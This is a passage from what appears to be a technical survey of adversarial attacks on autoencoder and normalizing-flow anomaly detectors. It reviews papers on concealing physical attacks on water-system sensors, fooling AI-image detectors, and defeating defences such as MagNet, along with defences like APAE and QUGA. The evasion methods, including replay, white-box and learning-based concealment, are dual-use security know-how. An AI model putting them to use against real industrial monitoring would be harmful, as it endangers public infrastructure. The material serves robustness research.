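| (0.52, 0.48) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.0008 | 0.03 |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| (60, 40) | (50, 50) | 200 | 70.7 |
| (50, 50) | (50, 50) | 0 | 69.3 |

The detector works well for (1, 0), where the sensors disagree. But (50, 50), where both readings are 50 times the normal maximum, gets a better score than an ordinary input such as (0.52, 0.48). An attacker whose interference has produced (60, 40) can therefore avoid the alarm by reporting (50, 50) instead.

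Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that every linear autoencoder has this weakness once it is fully trained. Their proof starts with principal component analysis, which finds the $d$ directions in which the data vary most and projects each input onto the flat surface that they span. If the columns of $V$ are these directions, the reconstruction of a row vector $a$ is $aVV^{\mathsf T}$. For any point on the surface, $a=cV^{\mathsf T}$, this gives

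$$aVV^{\mathsf T}=cV^{\mathsf T}VV^{\mathsf T}=cV^{\mathsf T}=a,$$

because the columns are orthonormal and $V^{\mathsf T}V$ is therefore the identity matrix. The error is zero however large $c$ is, so some inputs with perfect scores lie arbitrarily far from the data. A fully trained linear autoencoder projects onto the same surface.

Autoencoders used in practice are nonlinear, but those with ReLU units can behave linearly outside the range of the training data. A ReLU is linear except where it switches between zero and a positive output. Beyond the edge of the data, there may be no more switches, in which case the whole network is a linear function. Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on two-dimensional data and found areas of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the training set. In one case, the error there was lower than in much of the area that the normal data occupied.

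Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, which largely prevents this problem. But when the normal data form two clusters, the reconstruction error with these units can also be low in the empty space between them.

The researchers found both kinds of failure in a convolutional autoencoder trained on MNIST digits. They limited its code to two numbers so that it could not learn to copy its input, and searched the latent space on a grid. They decoded each point into an image, passed the image through the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error. In a model trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, a code far from those of the training images produced a shape that did not look like any of the three. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. In a model trained on the digits 0 and 1, a blend of the two had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the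 training images.

These gaps are so large partly because the decoder itself produced the images. It made each one from two numbers, so the reconstruction error is zero if the encoder recovers those numbers. Real handwritten digits keep some error because two numbers cannot describe them exactly. Still, any threshold that accepts real digits would also accept these shapes. Bouman and Heskes call them adversarial anomalies, although they did not create them by making small changes to existing inputs.

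The failures appeared in only some models, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. A region of low error could also vanish after one pass through the training data and return after the next. A defender with only normal data can't easily tell whether a detector is affected. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for anomalous inputs with low reconstruction error before using a detector, and suggest projected gradient descent when the code has too many dimensions for a grid search.

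### Hiding an attack on a water system

An attacker must conceal a particular anomaly, which is harder than finding any input with a low error. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in water distribution systems. In these systems, small computers called programmable logic controllers read the sensors and operate the pumps and valves. They report to a central monitoring system, which passes the readings to the anomaly detector. The attacker interferes with the physical process and falsifies some of the reports. The Stuxnet malware likewise changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges and reported false readings.

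Attacks on images usually limit the size of the perturbation so that a person won't notice it. When the detector monitors sensors, the attacker is mainly limited by how many sensors they can falsify, and the false values can be far from the true ones. But the false values must be consistent with the other sensors' readings, because the autoencoder has learned how the readings normally vary together. Erba and colleagues considered attackers with different levels of access.

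| Attacker | Can read | Can change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | All sensors | All sensors | Controls the central monitoring system |
| Partially constrained | All sensors | Some sensors | Intercepts all reports but can falsify those from only one substation |
| Fully constrained | Some sensors | The same sensors | Controls one substation |

They tested three ways to choose the false readings. The simplest is a replay attack, which sends recordings from a day when nothing was wrong. In the white-box attack, the attacker finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error and tries other values from its normal range. The attacker keeps adjusting sensors until the total error falls below the threshold or the attack reaches its limit on attempts.

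In the learning-based attack, the attacker knows little about the detector and cannot test inputs on it, since a failed test might raise the alarm. The attacker records normal readings and trains another autoencoder on them. During the attack, this network turns the abnormal readings into more normal ones, and the attacker reports its output. This works because both autoencoders learn the same physical regularities.

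The researchers used BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 sensors, and recordings from WADI, a real test facility in Singapore with 82 sensors. They targeted an existing open-source detector that averages the reconstruction error over several readings before deciding whether to raise an alarm. They measured its recall, the share of readings taken during a physical attack that it flagged.

| Dataset | Sensors changed | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Learning-based |
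|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | All | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL | Those of one controller | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI | All | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI | Those of one controller | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

An attacker who can falsify every sensor does best with a simple replay. If the attacker controls fewer sensors, the replayed values may conflict with the genuine ones. On BATADAL, with sensors chosen to suit the attacker, replay made the detector more likely to raise an alarm unless it covered at least 40 of the 43 sensors. Erba and colleagues concluded that replay attacks fail if the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors, but this does not fit their WADI results, where replaying as few as three well-chosen sensors reduced recall.

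On WADI, the white-box attack cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by changing only 4 of the 82 sensors. The learning-based attack was weaker there but needs much less information. When the attacker's read access was also limited to one controller's sensors, this attack still reduced recall to 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI. About 16 hours of normal WADI recordings were enough to train the attacker's network. The same false readings also worked against two detectors with other neural network designs, which predict current readings from earlier ones.

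Erba and colleagues then ran the detector live at the WADI facility and repeated five physical manipulations that lasted between 1 and 22 minutes. It detected four of them when they were unconcealed, and none when the researchers concealed them with either the white-box or the learning-based attack. The test was small and assumed an attacker who could change every sensor.

### Raising the error instead

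An attacker can also make a normal input look anomalous. Many false alarms might lead operators to ignore the detector or raise its threshold, so a real anomaly could go unnoticed.

In the two-sensor example, suppose the threshold for the squared error is 0.02. An attacker has to move (0.5, 0.5) by just over 0.14, to slightly beyond (0.6, 0.4), to trigger a false alarm, but has to move (1, 0) by about 0.57, to (0.6, 0.4), to hide it. The further an anomaly is from anything the decoder can produce, the larger the change needed to hide it. Hiding an anomaly also requires a close match between the input and its reconstruction, whereas any sufficiently large mismatch will cause a false alarm. A deep network can amplify small changes to its input, which makes false alarms even easier to trigger.

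This easier kind of attack works against the three detectors of AI-generated images that Demchenko and colleagues studied. The detectors flag an image as fake when its reconstruction error is low, because an image generator's own autoencoder tends to reconstruct that generator's images well. AEROBLADE uses the error directly, HFI subtracts the error for a blurred copy, and RDD adds a comparison with a rotated copy. The researchers used 300 fake images from three generators and 100 real photographs.

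Detector performance was measured by the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake image as more likely to be fake than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. All three detectors generally fell to 0.5 or below when the attacker could change each pixel by 3 or 4 levels out of 255. Perturbations made against one generator's autoencoder also worked when the detector used another generator's autoencoder. Light JPEG compression weakened the attack slightly, but stronger compression also made it harder for the detectors to separate real images from fakes.

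RDD's optional second score may offer a defence. It measures how well a diffusion model can remove noise from the image's latent code. On unaltered images from one generator, this score was almost useless, with an AUROC close to 0.5. It became more informative as the perturbation grew, because the attack pushed the latent codes away from those the diffusion model had learned. Adding it made RDD harder to fool, especially with the latent attack. But the attacks targeted only the autoencoder, and the researchers did not test an attack on both scores.

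### Adversarial training without anomalies

Erba and colleagues argued that adversarial training could not protect an industrial detector because the defender has no examples of attacks to train on. Other researchers avoided this problem by perturbing normal inputs or their latent codes. In 2020, Salehi and colleagues introduced ARAE, which makes small changes to normal inputs during training and, as Bouman and Heskes describe it, minimises the effect of those changes on the latent code. A stable code is meant to capture meaningful features of the normal data, so that the network reconstructs anomalies less well.

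ARAE does not guarantee that anomalies have a high reconstruction error. In the two-sensor example, halving the encoder's weights and doubling the decoder's would halve every change in the code but leave every reconstruction the same, including the perfect one at (50, 50). Bouman and Heskes doubt that ARAE produces a reliable detector, because an anomaly's code can be close to those of normal inputs.

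Khazaie, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection with Adversarially Learned Perturbations of Latent Space*, perturbed the autoencoder's latent code. A second network learns to add perturbations that raise the reconstruction error, while the autoencoder learns to cancel them. Because the autoencoder is trained only on normal inputs, it should be worse at cancelling them for anomalies. In tests on MNIST that treated one digit as normal and the rest as anomalies, the average AUROC rose from 95.42% for an ordinary autoencoder to 97.65%. Adding random noise instead gave 95.95%.

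The comparison somewhat favors the method because the researchers used 150 known anomalies to choose which version of the model to keep, and reported the best of three anomaly scores. The results show that the method is better at detecting ordinary anomalies, but the researchers did not test whether it is also better at detecting anomalies that an attacker tries to hide.

### Searching for a better code

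Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, changed how the detector computes its score. They used data from an industrial test facility and considered an attacker who disguises the effects of physical attacks as normal readings. Their method, the Approximate Projection Autoencoder (APAE), treats the encoder's output as a first guess and then improves the code by gradient descent:

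$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\alpha\,\nabla_z\|x-D(z_t)\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. If the search were perfect, it would find the decoder output closest to $x$. The score, now measured as a distance and not squared, would be

$$s(x)=\min_z\|x-D(z)\|_2 .$$

If the score is the distance from the input to the closest output of the decoder $D$, an attacker who changes the input by $\delta$ can change the score by at most $\|\delta\|_2$. Let $D(z)$ be the closest output to the altered input. The original input is at most $\|\delta\|_2$ further from $D(z)$, so its score is at most $\|\delta\|_2$ higher than the altered input's. Swapping the two inputs shows that the altered input's score is also at most $\|\delta\|_2$ higher than the original's. If the threshold is 1 and an anomaly has a score of 5, the attacker has to move it by at least 4 to hide it.

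In an ordinary autoencoder, a small change to the input can make the encoder produce a very different code. Part of an anomaly's score may come from a poor code, and an attacker can remove that part with a small change that steers the encoder to a better one. APAE removes it in advance by searching for a better code itself. This search also lowers the scores of normal inputs, so the defender can set a lower threshold.

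The guarantee holds only if the search finds the best code. Gradient descent can stop at a worse one, and an attacker might choose inputs for which this happens. Even with a perfect search, the detector would not flag (50, 50), because the decoder can reproduce it exactly.

APAE also divides each sensor's error by a typical error for that sensor, so that a few sensors that the network always reconstructs badly don't dominate the score. This can improve detection but does not strengthen the guarantee.

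### Proving a bound on the error

Testing many inputs can reveal large errors, but it cannot prove that there are no larger ones. Böing, Roy and colleagues, in *Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders via Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks*, addressed this in 2020 with QUGA, a method that calculates an autoencoder's worst error over a region $A$ chosen by the user:

$$\mathrm{wce}(f,A)=\sup_{x\in A}\;\mathrm{dist}\big(x,f(x)\big), \qquad f(x)=D(E(x)).$$

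The region contains infinitely many inputs, so QUGA turns the problem into a logical formula. The formula describes the calculation performed by each unit of the network, restricts the input to $A$, and requires the error to exceed a number $\varepsilon$. A program called a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then either returns an input that meets all of these conditions or proves that the error never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in the region.

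QUGA repeats this with different values of $\varepsilon$ and narrows the range by binary search. In the two-sensor example, let the region be the square where both readings are between 0 and 1. The error is the largest difference in either reading, which is $|x_1-x_2|/2$. For $\varepsilon=0.4$, the solver would find an input such as (1, 0). For $\varepsilon=0.6$, it would prove that none exists. Further steps would bring the two limits as close as desired to the worst error of 0.5.

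Böing and colleagues tested autoencoders that compress 35 input values into a code of 5, using artificial sine curves and heartbeat recordings. They compared QUGA's results with the largest error among randomly sampled inputs.

| Data | Worst error found by QUGA | Worst error found by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Sine curves, four regions | 0.266 to 0.422 | 0.189 to 0.255 |
| Heartbeats, eight regions | 0.766 to 1.453 | 0.546 to 1.255 |

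Random sampling underestimated the worst error in every region, by 13% to 40%. A gradient-based attack would probably have come closer, but only the solver can provide an upper limit on the error.

If an upper limit on the error over the normal region is below the detector's threshold, no input in that region can trigger a false alarm. This limit does not rule out hidden anomalies, which would require proof that the error stays above the threshold throughout an abnormal region. In principle, the same solver could check this if the third condition required a small error instead of a large one. For the two-sensor detector, it would then find the input (50, 50).

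QUGA works with linear and ReLU units, and with regions bounded by flat surfaces. Its main limitation is that the solver's running time can grow exponentially with problem size. Böing and colleagues could not apply their implementation to networks for MNIST, but they expected solvers designed for neural networks to do better.

### Detecting altered network traffic

A defender can also leave the autoencoder unchanged and add another detector for evasion. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) tried this against PANDA, an attack framework by Swain and colleagues. PANDA converts a sequence of 235 network packets into a square black-and-white image with one row per packet. An attacker can then use the fast gradient sign method to lower the reconstruction error of malicious traffic by changing only the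 32 columns that record the time between packets, so the addresses and other packet fields stay the same.

One of the new detectors measures the share of total reconstruction error in those 32 columns. It flagged 99.7% of the altered sequences and only 2 of 39,058 unaltered ones. The other is a small autoencoder trained only on packet timing. It flagged 98.6% of the altered sequences, with 1 false alarm in 1,342. The first detector did much worse on two kinds of attack on one smart light bulb, catching only 28% and 24% of the altered sequences.

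Neither test behind these high scores used traffic that could still evade the basic intrusion detector after conversion into real packets. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as ordinary packet files, they had to round the times to whole microseconds and keep the packets in order. They found that the reconstruction error then returned almost to its original value, so the basic detector would probably have caught the traffic anyway. They tested the first new detector on altered images that had not gone through this step, and the second on saved files in which most of the evasion had already failed.

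Both new detectors also rely on the attacker changing the timing. Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed an attacker who was unaware of the detectors, and acknowledged that one who altered other packet fields might evade both.

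## Autoencoders used to detect attacks on classifiers

An autoencoder can also protect an image classifier from attackers who want to change the label it gives. The defender uses the autoencoder to reject altered images or repair them, and can train it on clean images alone, without guessing which attacks will come. Several such defences worked well against attackers who ignored the autoencoder, but the best-known one failed when an attacker took the defence into account.

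### The off-manifold hypothesis

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise. Many researchers therefore think that natural images lie close to a surface, called a manifold, with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. According to the off-manifold hypothesis, adversarial examples usually lie away from this surface, where the classifier had no training data. If so, an autoencoder trained on clean images should either reconstruct an adversarial example badly, which lets the defender detect it, or pull it back towards the surface, which removes the perturbation.

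The two-sensor autoencoder from the previous section illustrates both effects. It replaces each of the two readings with their mean, so its surface is the line on which the readings agree. Suppose an attacker changes (0.5, 0.5) to (0.56, 0.52). This change combines a move of (0.04, 0.04) along the line with a move of (0.02, −0.02) away from it. The autoencoder reconstructs the input as (0.54, 0.54), which removes the second move but keeps the first. The reconstruction error measures only the move that was removed. If an attacker can fool the classifier by moving along the surface, the error therefore won't reveal the attack and the reconstruction won't undo it.

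### MagNet: reject the worst and repair the rest

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, built a defence around this idea. It leaves the classifier unchanged and handles each image in two stages.

First, one or more detectors decide whether to reject the image. The simplest detector rejects an image if an autoencoder's reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen set this threshold using clean images, so that the detector wrongly rejected at most 0.1% of them on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

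Some perturbations are too small for this test, so on CIFAR-10 they added a second kind of detector, which compares the classifier's answers before and after reconstruction. If $P$ and $Q$ are the class probabilities for the image and for its reconstruction, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

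When the classifier is very confident, the softmax can hide the difference. With two classes, logit margins of 20 and 10 both give a probability above 99.99%. MagNet therefore divides the logits by a temperature of 10 or 40 before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 10, the same margins give 88% and 73%.

In the second stage, a "reformer" passes each accepted image through an autoencoder, and the classifier labels the reconstruction instead of the original.

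Meng and Chen tested MagNet against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an iterative version of it, and two attacks that search for very small changes, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and moves the image just past the nearest decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that disappears once the label is wrong. In this table, an image counts as correct if MagNet rejects it or the classifier labels it correctly. The $L_0$ norm is the number of changed pixels.

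| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, larger budget | 91.1% | 100% | 40.5% | 100% |
| Iterative, max norm, larger budget | 72.0% | 100% | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Iterative, $L_2$, larger budget | 76.6% | 100% | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, $L_2$ | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, max norm | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 83.0% |
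| Carlini–Wagner, $L_0$ | 0% | 92.0% | 0% | 77.5% |

Some of the MNIST attacks were too weak to test MagNet seriously, since the undefended classifier still labelled 91% of the FGSM images correctly. The results against Carlini–Wagner attacks are more impressive. MagNet also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

The reformer and detectors were complementary. When Meng and Chen set the attack to produce more confident wrong answers, the perturbations grew, so the reformer corrected fewer images but the detectors caught more. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dipped at intermediate confidence levels but stayed above 80%.

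### Autoencoders on the classifier's hidden layers

A tiny perturbation in the input can grow as successive layers of a classifier amplify it. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020), Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues therefore looked for attacks in the hidden layers. Using only clean images, they trained a separate autoencoder on the activations at the end of each main block of the classifier.

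Each autoencoder gives two numbers, the reconstruction error and the $L_2$ norm of the latent code. The reconstruction error estimates how far the activations lie from the surface formed by normal data. The norm shows whether their position on that surface is unusual, because training also pushes the codes of normal data towards a fixed distribution. A final detector combines the numbers from all the layers.

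Wójcik and colleagues compared three ways to train this final detector. The first version was trained on examples of the same attack used in the test, and the second only on FGSM examples. Both used the full latent codes instead of the two numbers. The third was trained only on clean data and used an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and treats points that become separated after few splits as outliers. This table gives the range of AUROC scores over two classifier designs and three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. BIM is the iterative version of FGSM.

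| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on FGSM only | Trained on clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78–0.99 |
| BIM | 0.99–1.00 | 0.92–0.99 | 0.80–0.98 |
| PGD | 0.97–1.00 | not tested | 0.71–0.94 |
| DeepFool | 0.78–0.97 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.62–0.89 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.95–0.98 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.62–0.90 |

The nearly perfect scores depend on knowing the attack in advance. Without any adversarial examples, the detector sometimes scored only slightly above chance (0.5) against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner.

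The experiments mostly support the off-manifold hypothesis. As the perturbations grew, the reconstruction error changed more than the length of the code, and it usually detected attacks better. But for PGD attacks on one of the two classifiers, code length alone worked better than reconstruction error on two of the three datasets. Wójcik and colleagues did not explain why this detector also became better at recognising PGD examples as the attack ran for more steps. FGSM examples were detectable in early layers, while stronger attacks were often detectable only in the last ones.

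### One small autoencoder with two signals

Training an autoencoder for every block takes time and memory. In *Nowhere to Hide*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used a single autoencoder with only three convolutional layers. For each image, they recorded the reconstruction error and how the classifier's output changed when it was given the reconstruction instead. On CIFAR-10, they measured this change with the KL divergence between the two sets of class probabilities. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they recorded only whether the top label changed. They then used an isolation forest trained on 400 clean images to identify unusual pairs of these two values.

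The two signals complement each other, much like MagNet's two stages. PGD examples had large reconstruction errors but little change in the classifier's answer, while Carlini–Wagner examples showed the opposite.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, share detected | ImageNet, share detected |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 100% |
| BIM | 100% | 64–66% |
| PGD | 100% | 98–100% |
| DeepFool | 83% | 61% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 79–85% | 60–84% |

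The detector raised false alarms on about 10% of clean CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, the reported precision implies that it flagged between 14 and 23 of the 50 clean images in each test, a false-alarm rate that would make it impractical.

Liu and colleagues also reported that MagNet detected only 7% of attacks on average, compared with 96% for their own method. But MagNet's threshold allowed false alarms on only 0.8% of clean images, and the detection rate does not count images that its reformer corrects. A fairer comparison is with NIC, a detector that trains extra models for every layer of the classifier. NIC detected 82% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10%, similar to that of Liu and colleagues' method.

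### When the attacker knows about the autoencoder

In all these tests, the attacker optimised against the classifier and ignored the autoencoder. But both networks are differentiable, so an attacker can attack them together as one larger network. Meng and Chen acknowledged this, arguing that the combined system must have adversarial examples of its own unless it agrees with human judgement everywhere. When they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack through the reformer, accuracy fell to zero.

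MagNet trains eight autoencoders together, with a penalty for resembling one another, and picks one at random as the reformer, which reconstructs inputs before they are classified. In its tests, the attacker knew how the autoencoders had been trained but not their weights. On CIFAR-10, an attack made against one autoencoder almost always succeeded if the defender had picked the same one, but accuracy was above 90% if the defender had picked another. With a random pick, accuracy was about 81%, roughly what would be expected if the attacker guessed correctly one time in eight and accuracy was 92% the rest of the time. However, an attacker could prepare for more than one autoencoder.

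Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, prepared for many. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for a single image $x'$ that would fool all of them:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big)+d\sum_j\max\big(S_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big).$$

Here $R_j$ is a reformer, and $\ell$ measures how far the classifier is from giving the attacker's chosen label to the reformed image. $S_j$ is a detector's score and $\tau_j$ its threshold, so the last term is zero once the image passes every detector. The attacker's practice detectors were stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so the resulting image was more likely to pass the defender's detectors.

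| Dataset | Success, no defence | Success, MagNet | Average $L_2$ change, no defence | Average $L_2$ change, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

MagNet forced the attacker to make somewhat larger changes but stopped almost none of the attacks, even though the attacker never saw the defender's weights. Meng and Chen had designed the random choice for this setting.

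According to *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), MagNet was also less effective when attackers who knew nothing about it used EAD, an attack that limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes (the $L_1$ norm).

Later papers on autoencoder defences often didn't test them against attackers who knew about the defence. Wójcik and colleagues reported no attack on their detector, and Liu and colleagues explicitly assumed that attackers were unaware of theirs. Both detectors use signals that an attacker could try to keep within the normal range, so their detection rates are little guide to how well they would work against a determined attacker. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) also leaves out attackers who know about the autoencoder, and tests only one kind of patterned noise.

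### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Other recent work does test detectors against adaptive attacks. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) also trains on clean images, but replaces the autoencoder with small "student" networks that learn to imitate the internal features of a "teacher" network. A large disagreement between students and teacher suggests an attack. Rojas attacked the classifier and the detector together, with a max-norm budget of 0.1 and the detector's false-alarm rate set to 10%. On MNIST the attack failed against every detector he tried. On SVHN it succeeded about 20% of the time against his own detector and almost always against the other three. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it usually defeated all of them. The attack used only 20 steps and no random restarts, compared with Carlini and Wagner's 10,000 steps, so a stronger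 attack might also defeat the detectors that held up on MNIST and SVHN.

Detectors that use the classifier's internal features have also performed poorly. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) introduces a detector that checks for inconsistencies between layers. Against an attacker with full knowledge of it, the detector alone gave a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% at a 5% false-alarm rate. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies images that have turned into visual noise but keep their original label. The detectors it tests that measure distances between internal features all failed against an adaptive attack. One of them, whose threshold was set on the same images used to fit it, flagged every adaptive example but also 77% of new clean images.

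Training a detector against adaptive attacks has produced the clearest recent progress. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) start with a copy of the classifier and train it on images designed to fool both the original and the copy. The trained copy, or verifier, rejects an image if it assigns too little probability to the original classifier's answer. With perturbations limited to 8/255 in max norm and about 5% of clean images wrongly rejected, the verifier missed 51% to 57% of successful attacks. Four standard detectors missed 97% to 100% of the attacks aimed at them.

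Nearly all of the protection came from the adaptive training. Without it, the share of attacks that got past the verifier in one CIFAR-10 test rose from 54% to almost 100%. The protection also depended on the type of perturbation, because the training had used only the max norm. Under an $L_2$ limit, 38% of attacks got through on one dataset but about 95% on the other two. Even the best of these detectors therefore misses about half of the attacks it was trained to catch, and it loses the original advantage of needing only clean images.

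### Noticing an attack on the autoencoder itself

If the autoencoder is the target, can its own output reveal the attack? For large changes to the reconstruction, geometry gives a partial answer. Let $e$ be the $L_2$ distance between the original image $x$ and its reconstruction, and let the attack move the reconstruction by a distance $B$ using a perturbation no larger than $\epsilon$. By the triangle inequality, the altered image $x'$ has a reconstruction error of at least

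$$\|x'-D(E(x'))\|_2\;\ge\;B-\epsilon-e .$$

With $e=3$, $\epsilon=1$ and an alarm threshold of 4, any attack that moves the reconstruction by more than 8 sets off the alarm, even if the attacker knows about the alarm. Anyone who can compare the input with the output can therefore easily notice a 7 that comes out as a 0. But in the scenario Kos and colleagues described, the receiver has only the latent code and sees an ordinary-looking 0. Encoding the output again, as in their reconstruction feedback loop, may not help, because a successful latent attack and a genuine 0 can have almost the same code.

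The error is also less useful when the attack causes moderate damage. After the attacks by Demchenko and colleagues, AI-generated images had errors much like those of real photographs, so they would have been hard to detect from the same error. Attacks that hide an anomaly are even harder to detect this way because they are designed to lower the error.

Carlini and Wagner found a related effect in APE-GAN, a defence that uses a generative network to clean images before classification. The cleaned images were an average distance of 5.8 from the originals, compared with 4.3 for the attacked images. Cleaning also made faint lines in the attacked images more pronounced. A defender without the originals can't measure these distances, but might notice that the network had strengthened a pattern instead of removing it.

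The autoencoder's internal activations may contain further evidence. Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error*, compared each unit's activation with its activations on 7,000 clean images. The share of clean activations at least as high gives a p-value, which is small when the activation is unusually high. The method then searches for the group of units whose p-values are jointly the most surprising. If $N_\alpha$ of the $N$ units in a group have p-values below $\alpha$, the score is

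$$N\left[\frac{N_\alpha}{N}\log\frac{N_\alpha/N}{\alpha}+\Big(1-\frac{N_\alpha}{N}\Big)\log\frac{1-N_\alpha/N}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

Among 1,000 units, about 50 should have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The score is zero if 50 do and about 70 if 150 do. Sorting the units by p-value can find the highest-scoring group without trying every combination.

This method separated attacked images from clean ones in the autoencoder's first layer with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.97 on Fashion-MNIST and about 1.00 on MNIST. In most of the deeper layers, the AUROC was near or below 0.5 because the autoencoder had mapped the altered images to normal-looking codes. These attacks targeted a separate classifier, so the autoencoder could discard much of the perturbation. An attack on the autoencoder itself has to change the latent code or the output, so its traces might appear in different layers.

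## Attacks on the likelihoods of flow models

A normalizing flow can calculate the likelihood of any input, which is a more direct sign of whether the input is unusual than reconstruction error. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) showed that small changes to an image can sharply lower its likelihood, and can also give a meaningless image a high likelihood.

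### An exact likelihood for every input

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that turns data into simple noise, usually with a standard normal distribution, and noise back into data. Each input has exactly one code, with as many entries as the input, so unlike most autoencoders, a flow doesn't compress the data.

If $g$ is the function from data to noise, the change-of-variables formula gives the log-likelihood of an input:

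$$\log p(x)=\log p_z\big(g(x)\big)+\log\big|\det J_g(x)\big| .$$

The first term is the log-density of the code under the noise distribution $p_z$. In the second, $J_g(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$, and its determinant measures how much the flow expands volumes near $x$. For example, if the data are normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, the flow $g(x)=100x$ turns them into standard normal noise. It stretches every interval to 100 times its length, so the density at each data point is 100 times the density at its code.

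Determinants of large matrices take a long time to compute, so flows use layers that make them easy. The coupling layers in RealNVP and GLOW, the two flows that Pope and colleagues attacked, split their input into halves $u_1$ and $u_2$ and output

$$v_1=u_1,\qquad v_2=u_2\odot e^{s(u_1)}+t(u_1),$$

where $s$ and $t$ are neural networks and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Since $v_1$ equals $u_1$, anyone can recompute $s$ and $t$ and undo the layer. The logarithm of its determinant is just the sum of the entries of $s(u_1)$.

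A VAE usually provides only a lower bound on the likelihood, so flows looked like a better tool for spotting abnormal inputs. *InFlow* (Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, which is to train the flow to maximise the likelihood of normal data, then flag any input whose log-likelihood is below a threshold. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) applies flow likelihoods to features of medical images.

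Using low likelihood to detect unfamiliar images can fail even without an attack. Researchers usually report the negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower score means a more likely image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), a GLOW model trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10 gave the house numbers in SVHN an average score of 2.39. GLOW's average for CIFAR-10's own test images is about 3.4, so the model rated the unfamiliar images as more likely. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what the image shows.

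### Moving the likelihood in both directions

Pope and colleagues used PGD with a max-norm limit and with the log-likelihood in place of a classifier's loss. The limits below are in pixel levels out of 255.

The first attack lowers the likelihood of normal images. On CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by at most one level raised GLOW's average score from 3.4 to 6.3 bits per dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this increase is equivalent to halving the image's likelihood about 8,900 times. On LSUN bedroom photographs, the score rose from 2.4 to 5.5 with changes of at most one level per pixel, and to 27.0 with changes of at most eight.

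Random noise of the same size raises the scores much less than an attack does. With a budget of eight levels, noise raised RealNVP's score from 2.9 to 5.8 on CelebA and from 2.7 to 4.8 on LSUN. A 50-step attack raised the scores to 24.9 and 19.8, increases about eight times as large as those from noise. The attack was still getting stronger between 20 and 50 steps, so a longer one would probably have raised the scores further.

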